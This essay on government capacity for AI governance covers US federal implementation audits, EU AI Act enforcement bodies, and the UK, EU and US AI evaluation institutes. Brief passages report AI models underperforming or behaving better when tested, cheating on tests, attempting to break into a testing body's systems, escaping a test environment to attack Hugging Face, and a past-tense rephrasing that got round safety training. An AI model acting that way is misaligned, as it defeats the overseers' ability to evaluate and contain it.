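# How government capacity and decision-making quality shape the governance of advanced AI

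## What are government capacity and decision quality, and what does advanced AI demand of them?

Government capacity is a state's ability to do what it sets out to do, such as collect a tax or keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. Political scientists have long studied it as a cause of economic growth, civil peace and stable democracy. More recently it has become a concern of AI governance, the field that deals with the laws, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Nearly every proposal in that field gives a government a job, such as testing a model, reading a company's incident report or ordering a data centre to shut a system down. Whether any official could do that job is a separate question from whether the proposal is wise. Decision quality is how well officials choose with the evidence and time they have.

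Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors. A single general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and answer a chemistry question. Some of the successors may be "transformative", meaning they would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Frontier developers are the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability.

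### Four kinds of ability

Definitions of state capacity differ, but most describe a government's ability to achieve its goals using staff, money, information, legal authority and organisation. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines it as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. For example, a pesticide ban removes the product from shops in a high-capacity state but changes very little in a low-capacity one.

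Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, sort the abilities that a modern state needs into extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and enforcing the law) and administrative (making policy, delivering services, regulating commerce). They warn against inferring capacity from results, because a state that does nothing may be unable to act or may have decided not to. A country with no AI rules could be in either position, and hiring inspectors would help only if it lacks the ability to act. They also note that a state's abilities can vary across policy areas. A state can have capacity in general and still lack most of what AI governance needs. For example, it might tax everyone accurately and run excellent hospitals, yet have no staff who have ever tested an AI model, no plan for an AI emergency, and no consistent process for deciding AI policy.

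Regulatory capacity is the part of state capacity used to write, monitor, enforce and revise rules for an industry. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) tries to explain why a large market alone does not let a government shape global rules. It divides regulatory capacity into expertise, coherence (one body is clearly responsible, so agencies do not compete for the job) and the legal authority to punish. A poor country that collects taxes badly could still build one first-rate AI regulator. But that regulator could not respond in time to an emergency if every order had to wait for a ninety-day hearing, and it would make bad decisions even with excellent staff if its board chose targets based on news coverage.

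*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability" more narrowly, to mean one function that a government can perform on one target. Pairing "contain" with "compute", for example, means that officials can cut off the computing power on which a system runs. Capacity is the general endowment behind such capabilities. A government might have only one response capability, such as a standing agreement with the country's only large data centre to cut its power within the hour, but have no AI regulator, weak ministries and no sensible way to judge when to invoke the agreement.

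Decision quality is how well a choice uses the evidence, options and time available when somebody makes it. *Decision Quality*, from the McCombs School of Business, lists six ingredients: correct framing of the problem, feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. The list deliberately leaves out the outcome, but people find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave twenty students descriptions of medical decisions, including one to perform a heart operation with an 8% chance of killing the patient, and asked them to rate the decisions from −3 to 3. The physician's choice to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were the same.

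By this reasoning, a regulator that permits a model after careful tests has not decided badly just because someone later finds a way to abuse it. Baron and Hershey do allow that an outcome is fair evidence of a decision's quality when outsiders cannot see what the decision-maker knew. That exception probably covers a good deal of AI policy, where much of the evidence is a commercial or state secret. A government can also make a good decision and be unable to carry it out. For example, a cabinet with one brilliant adviser may correctly conclude that a foreign company's model should come off the market, but have no law, inspectors or other means to remove it.

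### Analytical, operational and political capacity

*Policy Capacity*, a 2015 public administration article by Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett in the journal *Policy and Society*, distinguishes three kinds of skill. Analytical capacity is the skill of finding out what is happening and which options would work. Operational capacity is the skill of turning a decision into action with the people and money available. Political capacity is the skill of winning and keeping the support that the action needs from legislators, other agencies and the public. Each exists at the level of the individual official, the organisation and the wider system, which makes nine combinations. An AI agency might employ an engineer who can scrutinise a safety test (analytical, individual) but lack the secure computers needed to rerun it (analytical, organisational).

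Not everyone counts politics as part of capacity. In *Policy capacity is necessary but not sufficient*, a paper on health reform, Gen and Wright (2015) use the term for technical abilities alone and argue that reformers also need public engagement and advocacy. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Under either definition, a technically excellent agency can fail because it lacks allies. It can also fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, and hiring more engineers does not fix that.

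### Six steps from a problem to a remedy

For a government to reduce a danger from AI, six things have to happen.

1. Notice: someone in government learns that there may be a problem.
2. Understand: people with the right skills work out what the problem is and how serious it is.
3. Decide: someone with responsibility chooses among the options in time.
4. Have authority: the law lets the government do what it has chosen.
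5. Carry out: officials put the choice into effect and check that it worked as ordered.
6. Correct: the government finds out what followed and changes course if it must.

Governments rely mainly on analytical capacity to notice and understand a problem, on political capacity to decide what to do and obtain the legal authority to do it, and on operational capacity to carry out the decision. They use all three to correct mistakes.

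An invented case shows how the steps depend on one another. In March, a frontier developer releases a model that passed the company's own tests for dangerous cyber skills. In May, an independent researcher connects it to ordinary hacking tools, and the combination breaks into a copy of the control software that several hundred water utilities use. This could happen even if the company was careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, and that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse when being evaluated than in other settings.

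The researcher emails the company and a general government address. If reading such emails is nobody's job, the state won't use its laboratory or emergency powers. If somebody does read the email, a technical team has to reproduce the attack and estimate how much the model adds to what attackers could already do with older tools. A team without the skill for this may dismiss the report as hype, or it may blame the wrong product, which a decisive minister with ample powers will then restrict.

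Suppose the team gets it right. The minister could ask the company for a fix, limit the model to vetted customers, or order it off the market. The choice is hard because the utilities' own security staff use the same model to find and repair holes, and they would lose it too if it were withdrawn completely. If departments argue for three weeks, the effect is the same as deciding to do nothing. If the minister quickly settles on vetted customers, the lawyers look for a power to impose the limit and find that product law covers only physical goods and computer-crime law covers only the attackers. The government can then only ask the company to comply, and the company can refuse, even though the government noticed the problem, understood it and decided correctly.

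Even when a government has the legal power to issue an order, someone still has to serve it and check that resellers obey it too. The implementation gap is the difference between what a law or order requires and what agencies do, and its size for existing AI rules is an empirical question. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose fraud-detection model flagged bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and unevenly because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

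Correction is the easiest step to forget. If the company also trains the model to refuse requests to attack control systems, somebody has to test that fix again in June. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense could get round a model's safety training, so without the test the earlier work may protect the utilities for only a few weeks. Somebody also has to lift the restriction once the utilities have repaired their software. Both *State capacity* (2025), a chapter from LSE Press, and the Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* count this ability to adapt as part of state capacity. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes reviewing AI controls every three or six months, with triggers that tighten them automatically between reviews. The triggers would matter more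 here, since three months is a long time for a water utility to stay exposed.

Bach and Newman give this kind of dependence a simple mathematical form. They multiply the components of regulatory capacity instead of adding them:

regulatory capacity = expertise × coherence × authority

If any score is zero, the product is zero. Multiplying the scores also means that a regulator with middling scores throughout can rank above one that is strong in most areas but very weak in another. For example, with made-up scores between 0 and 1, a regulator with 0.9 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for authority gets 0.081, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.125. Adding the scores would reverse the ranking, with 1.9 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

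The same arithmetic applies to the six steps if each step's probability of success assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. A government with a 90% chance at every step would complete all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

Bach and Newman justify the multiplication by intuition and do not estimate it. In practice, when one step fails and the government contributes nothing, the danger may still pass, because the company may repair its model without an order or a newspaper may find what the agency missed. How much a failed step matters probably depends on the threat. In a pilot exercise by Mengesha and colleagues, scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities studied, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios required few. The team relied on its own judgement, rated each capability at most twice, and treats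 the results as tentative.

### Why AI is harder than cars or medicines

Regulators of cars and medicines need the same six steps and have had decades to develop them. A company must show an agency trial results before selling a drug, and doctors report side effects afterwards. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses the US medicines regulator as a comparison and argues that governments should seriously consider a similar approval regime for frontier AI. It also recommends groundwork for officials to do before they apply one.

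The most obvious difference is how fast AI changes. A pill keeps the same chemistry after approval, but the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can become outdated as a result. For example, some set their requirements by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computing power while the model works on an answer, so a model can become more dangerous without getting closer to the threshold.

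A few companies also hold most of the knowledge. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the regulated company knows more about its product and its risks than the regulator does. A car regulator can buy a car and crash-test it. An AI regulator can put questions to a released model, but only the developer knows what data went into it, what safety problems arose during development, and how it performed in internal tests. The developer may also have a stronger model that it has not released, and building a comparable one as a check would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Disclosure laws could narrow the gap, but they cannot reveal what developers themselves do not know, which often includes why a model gave a particular output.

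Medicines agencies approve a drug for named conditions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. The same model may run in a hospital's triage software, a bank's fraud checks and a school's homework tool, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. The health, finance and education ministries each see only part of the problem. In Bach and Newman's terms, this is a problem of coherence. Appointing one lead agency solves it only in part, because that agency will not know hospitals as well as health officials do.

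Finally, the gravest harms have little precedent. Regulators have no record of AI catastrophes to study in the way that car regulators study crashes, and computer scientists cannot yet give the numerical assurances of reliability that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm, often breaks this kind of deadlock by putting a problem on the political agenda and briefly making new policy possible. In this case, though, the event that would settle the argument is the catastrophe that the policy is meant to prevent.

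None of these features is unique to AI, but the combination is unusual. Financial products also change fast and cross borders, and drug companies know things that their regulators do not. AI is easier to govern in one respect, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it for every user in an afternoon, whereas a car recall takes months. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download, copy and modify them, and the developer can't change those copies.

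### What catastrophe means

Writers on AI catastrophe mostly focus on one of three dangers. Misuse means people use AI to do harm on a vast scale, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking the power grid. Loss of control means AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to gain a dominance that no court, electorate or rival can check. Mengesha and colleagues plan for scenarios involving power concentration, loss of control, and AI combined with biology and with cyberattack, and they grade each as national, globally catastrophic or existential.

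Different dangers make different steps harder. In cases of misuse, the developer is often a potential ally, as with the water utilities, because it gains nothing from the attack. A system that has escaped control might conceal the evidence, which makes noticing harder. When power becomes concentrated, the government itself may be the offender. Bullock and colleagues borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of free societies living in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for its citizens to restrain and one too weak to govern. They argue that AI with human-level abilities could push a society out on either side. The monitoring and emergency powers that would protect the water utilities could also help a government silence its critics. Anyone who builds a risk model, an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, therefore has to decide whether to treat government as a safeguard,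 a hazard, or both.

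## Do governments carry out the AI rules they have already made?

Much of the evidence on whether governments carry out their AI rules comes from the United States, where researchers and auditors have checked federal rules one by one since 2022. Nearly all of those rules apply to the government itself, requiring agencies to publish plans, list their uses of AI and put someone in charge of it. In one respect such rules are easy to carry out, because an agency can comply without getting information from a company or facing one in court.

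### The first audit

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) was the first systematic check of whether the US government had carried out its own AI rules. It covered two executive orders, which are presidential instructions with the force of law, and one act of Congress. The AI Leadership Order of February 2019 promoted AI research and asked agencies to plan how they would regulate the technology. The Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020 dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI.

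The three Stanford researchers read each text line by line and listed every instruction, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", for a total of 45 requirements. Some had a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. Others set a task without a date or asked for continuing effort, such as treating AI as a research priority. In October and November 2022, the team searched for public evidence that each requirement had been met. A late report still counted as implemented. The team usually marked a result as unknown if it found nothing conclusive and the agency had no duty to report publicly.

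| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

Lawrence and colleagues summarise this as fewer than 40% verifiably implemented, though the actual share, 12 of 45, is 27%. Some of the missing items would have built capacity. For example, the government's personnel office had not created a job category for AI specialists or estimated how many each agency needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, had not issued the guidance on buying AI that Congress wanted by October 2021. It had issued a memo on how agencies should regulate AI, but about 16 months late.

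Under that memo, each agency with regulatory powers had to publish a plan by May 2021 that listed its legal authority over AI. The researchers identified 41 agencies that probably had this duty, and 36 of them (88%) had published nothing by November 2022. The Energy Department published a plan that said "None" in every section. The health department, by contrast, found 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI. An agency that has never looked up its powers will have to do so during an emergency, when its lawyers are needed for other work.

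The Trustworthy AI Order required most agencies outside defence and intelligence to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 168 (76%) had no inventory. Many of them may have had no AI to list, but of 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using or trying out AI, 23 (47%) had published nothing. The published inventories were also incomplete. Customs and Border Protection, for example, left out the face-recognition system it uses on travellers, although it runs a public website about the system.

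The main weakness of the method is that the researchers could count only what agencies had made public. They could not tell whether 26 of the 45 requirements had been carried out, so the true rate could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies had carried out none of the 26, to 84%, if they had carried out all of them. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated implementation, but they argue that an outsider's difficulty in finding the documents is also informative. That argument is good for the plans and inventories, which agencies had to publish, but much weaker for a duty such as giving another committee technical advice, which an agency could perform well without leaving a public record. The count also gives every requirement equal weight, whether it is a request for public comments or a workforce forecast.

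### Unable or unwilling?

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame missing expertise, weak leadership and too few staff. They cite an estimate that 60% of people who completed a machine-learning PhD in 2020 went into industry and less than 2% into government. They also cite a 2016 study by Alexander Bolton, Rachel Potter and Sharece Thrower of 22,000 regulations reviewed by the White House's regulatory review office. The study found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads at the office made it harder for presidents to advance even the rules they cared about most.

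Vague instructions made compliance even harder. A White House committee was supposed to decide which agencies had to write AI plans, but it published no list, and one of its members did not reply when the Stanford team asked. The definition of AI covered any artificial system "designed to approximate a cognitive task", with an exemption for AI inside common commercial products. Officials who wanted to comply first had to work out whether the order applied to their agency and which of its software was covered.

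But the audit cannot rule out that agencies were able to comply and didn't bother. President Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order after losing the 2020 election, and officials may have expected it to lapse. Agencies also tend to neglect duties that are far from their main work and carry no penalty if ignored. After the team released its first results in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Transportation Department, published an inventory or a statement that they had nothing to list. This is some evidence that they could have complied earlier, since they are unlikely to have acquired many AI experts in the meantime.

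### The improvement of 2024

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reached similar conclusions a year after the Stanford search. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of those agencies to correct or complete their inventories.

President Biden signed a new AI order in October 2023, and OMB followed it with a memo that gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined compliance at 266 agencies in October 2024. Among the 35 largest, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a written statement that they used no AI. All 24 of the major departments and agencies had done so, 19 of them on time. The paper also reports that GAO checked 13 management and staffing requirements with a March 2024 deadline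 and found all of them fully implemented.

They compare the 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published AI plans two years earlier. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure includes small commissions, such as the one that regulates ocean shipping, and covers plans for regulating other people's AI, which are harder to write than plans for managing an agency's own. When the 2024 team looked at all 266 agencies, it found a publicly named chief AI officer at only 80 (30%). Still, the improvement among large agencies is too big to be explained by differences in which agencies were counted.

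The change came mostly from clear deadlines, a responsible person at each agency and repeated requests from the White House, rather than from a wave of new specialists. Of the chief AI officers agencies had named, 89% already had another significant job, most often chief information officer, and only one agency had recruited from outside government. About 65% of agencies asked for no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer, which might pay for one or two people. The Defense Department was the exception, with a request for $435 million.

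Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 37 mentioned an internal AI governance body, but only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI and 9 explained how the safeguards worked. According to FedScoop's *Stanford report*, a news article on the study, one official the researchers interviewed felt that the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI. The researchers warned that short deadlines could encourage "compliance theater".

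### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but new OMB memos kept the chief AI officers and the inventories, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The aims did shift. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Desouza (2026) describes an administration focused on faster adoption and expects that the results may be uneven across agencies.

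The staff did not last as well. About a quarter of the government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of the people hired were therefore still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when mass firings and resignations began in February 2025. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000. Some chief AI officers stayed on, including those at Commerce and Veterans Affairs. At the health department, whose AI plan had been the best in the first audit, FedScoop reported that an undergraduate became acting chief AI officer and held the post only briefly.

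The job of federal chief AI officer does not yet seem to have become a profession. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 former officers and found that the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had, as one would expect if most of them held it alongside another job. Experience of overseeing AI may therefore not accumulate in any particular place.

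Inventories of AI use have become routine, but a complete inventory can still be uninformative. In 2024, agencies had to state whether each AI use fell under one of 19 common commercial tasks, such as summarising a long report. In 2025, a separate form asked each agency only which of 20 such tasks it used AI for. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compares the two years. The share of agencies that reported summarising long reports with commercial AI rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, partly because ticking one box is less work than describing every use. On the new form, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, without having to state what data it handled or who supervised it. The inventories therefore now contain the least detail about the government's most widespread AI. Agencies also have more to record, because their use of AI reportedly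 more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

### The Pentagon's empty posts

Auditors have followed the Defense Department for longer than most agencies, and its shortage of people is easier to see. In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce. The DoD Inspector General found that two founding documents for the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, were still in draft in June 2024, leaving the rest of the department unclear about the office's responsibilities. DefenseScoop reported that the office lost many senior leaders and technical employees in 2025.

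That office has a Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in military AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO report of October 2026 cited in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

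GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work, which the Pentagon divided among its offices and the armed services. By April 2026, 29 were unfinished. The council that should have coordinated the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. As a result, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports, Air Force officials had trouble learning from other parts of the department while they built their own oversight system. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both. The numbers don't show how much of the unfinished work is due to the vacancies, because leaders who care little about a programme tend to leave both its posts empty and its council idle.

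### Europe's missing authorities

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies as well as governments, so it needs officials who can enforce them. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks that businesses comply, and a notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. The European Commission may open a formal infringement procedure against a state that names no market surveillance authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

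*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany missed it, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In September 2025, the Irish government said it was one of the few that were fully ready, having named some 15 authorities (Kroet, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*). Naming that many authorities may satisfy the Act but still leave a company unsure which one to call, a problem Bach and Newman call a lack of coherence.

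Progress since then has been slow. According to the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine member states had named both authorities by 17 June 2026, twelve had done so in part and six had named none. If that count is right, at most nine met the 2025 deadline in full. Shadow AI Watch (2026) attributes a similar figure to the European Parliament's research service, which found in March 2026 that the Commission's official list included national contact points for eight of the 27 states.

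In November 2025, after the states' deadline for naming authorities had passed, the Commission proposed giving companies more time to meet the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Under the proposed package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would begin by December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices would begin by August 2028 instead of August 2027.

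These delays affect the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI more than they affect frontier developers, because the Act makes the Commission's AI Office mainly responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Even where such bodies exist, they may not have the staff to judge a frontier model.

### Does failing at paperwork predict failing at safety?

None of these audits compares an agency's record on plans and inventories with its record on dangerous work, so any claim that the two are linked has to be based on argument rather than on evidence from the audits.

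There are decent reasons to expect a link between failures in paperwork and failures in safety work. The same shortages cause both, since an agency without AI specialists can neither describe its AI systems properly nor test them. Some of the paperwork is also needed for safety. If researchers discover that attackers can make a popular assistant leak confidential files, somebody has to find out quickly which offices use it and for what. The 2025 inventories list 37 agencies that have Copilot, but somebody would have to contact those agencies to find out which offices use it and how.

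An agency's failure to produce a required report is weak evidence of what it could do in an emergency. Busy officials ration their effort, and an agency that ignores a report with no penalty attached might still respond quickly and fully to a real emergency. The Transportation Department had published no AI plan by late 2022, but that doesn't mean it can't ground an unsafe aeroplane. It contains the Federal Aviation Administration, which has decades of experience in keeping aircraft safe. Large agencies also did much better within two years, by 2024, with mostly the same officials in charge, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from low priority and unclear instructions.

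The later success is less reassuring for the same reason. A competent generalist can write a compliance plan in a few weeks, but recruiting and training people who can evaluate an AI system takes much longer, and White House attention can't get that done by a September deadline. So neither the 12% nor the 86% is a good guide to whether an agency could handle the water-utility attack described earlier.

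Empty posts are better evidence than late documents because they directly show a shortage of people to do the work. A case from weapons testing, though not specifically about AI, suggests how such a shortage can weaken oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* attributes this gap to the cuts.

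I take missed paperwork as a fair warning about how governments will handle monitoring and correction, but as weak evidence about how they will handle emergencies. Ordering a dangerous model offline is an emergency, and ministers will be watching. Retesting a fix, checking that resellers still obey an order, or reading the logs of a system that has worked well for a year is more like keeping an inventory, because it is dull and easy to postpone. GAO's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, one from each of ten military organisations, fits this reading, although GAO cautions that the sample is too small to represent the department. Four of the ten respondents said their offices had not identified their system's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs once it was in use.

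## Can regulators see and judge what AI developers are doing?

To judge a frontier developer's model, a government has to get the facts from the company and employ people who can interpret them, whereas an agency listing its own AI systems already has most of the facts. Three specialist bodies now do much of this work: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the European Union's AI Office, and a small US centre that has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

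### How a government learns about a model

Governments usually start with voluntary access, in which a developer lets government staff test a model before its release and the two sides agree what the staff may publish. UK AISI works largely this way, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. But the developer chooses which model to share and when. It might withhold a stronger system that only its own engineers use, or deliver the model so close to launch that the testers have time for only a few experiments.

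Mandatory reports give companies less choice over what to disclose. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document their general-purpose models, and requires providers of the most advanced ones to address risks such as loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But a company can't report what it hasn't discovered, and it has some room to decide that an awkward event falls outside the legal definition of an incident.

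A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to take the company's word. But its testers have a few weeks and a limited set of techniques, while criminals can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Models also cheat on tests, which can make them look more skilled than they are. AISI used an automated monitor to search its test records for cheating, and treated the count as a lower bound because the monitor could miss cases. In one cyber test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

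Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but has not reported. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, a public complaint tool, and a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But insiders often see only their own team's work, and they have a lot to lose. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned.

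Outside auditors may have skills that a government lacks. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. But an auditor without legal powers has access only to the logs and staff that the company makes available, and a company that pays for its audits can look for a lenient one.

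These channels are most useful together, because a whistleblower may know about a model the company withheld, and a government test may find a weakness no insider noticed. None of them helps much with dangers nobody has thought to look for.

### Three bodies compared

The three bodies differ most in money and legal power.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | Roughly $80 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
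| Staff | Very few, after departures | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Pay | Federal scale, with a ceiling of about $195,000 in 2025 | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 job adverts | EU civil-service scales |
| Powers over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
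| Publication | Stopped publishing test reports by August 2026 | Regular research and test results | Mostly guidance and codes of practice |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, puts the US center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The British government's new £120 million is worth about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 16 times the US center's annual budget, although the money may cover several years. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much as even the better British salaries.

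CAISSI cannot make a developer hand over a model. An executive order asks companies to submit new models for voluntary review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In September 2026 President Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that they were policing themselves.

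The Commerce Department, which includes CAISSI, does have strong powers. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that in effect made Anthropic, a frontier developer, take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the restriction within the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. CAISSI was not at the centre of the affair, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian summary of US press reports. The department therefore appears to have acted without relying much on its own testers.

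UK AISI has more money and expertise than CAISI but is in a similar legal position. UK AISI is a directorate of the science ministry and works with developers through agreements, including one with Google DeepMind. If a company refused to cooperate, UK AISI could complain publicly or ask ministers for help, but it could not fine the company.

### Europe's 36 evaluators

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article of the AI Act. Officials can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order a company to correct problems (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). They can evaluate a model before its release and restrict its access to the European market, according to *The EU can now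 inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 lets the AI Office examine a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk that could spread across the EU. These exams are not routine for every new model, so someone has to suspect a problem first. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post.

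The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit can bring in independent experts, and a lead scientific adviser supports its testing. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, with extra questions for providers of the riskiest models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says supervision before August had been very cooperative.

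Even a large fine deters less when the regulator has too few staff. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion hides a bad test result. The maximum fine is €300 million, but if officials have only a 5% chance of discovering the result, the expected fine is at most €15 million. The company may lose more than that by delaying a major release for a few weeks. More evaluators would raise the chance of discovery, and so would a good whistleblower channel, which costs much less.

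None of the three bodies scores well on Bach and Newman's formula, which multiplies expertise, coherence and authority. UK AISI has little authority, and CAISI has neither authority nor many staff. The AI Office has authority but will struggle to use it if it has to run several large investigations at once.

### CAISSI's move towards the White House

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. By October 2026 it was called CAISSI.

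CAISI's leadership has changed even more often. In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week. Sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and no reason became public. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, then became acting director. In August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

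In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the arrangement had already begun informally. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and a forthcoming report on risks.

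Critics fear that CAISSI will lose its independence and that the White House could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Officials who work for the president's advisers may also find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Others expect the move to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to the people who make AI decisions. Being closer could make the centre's warnings more useful, even if they were less thorough, because the president's advisers would be more likely to read them promptly.

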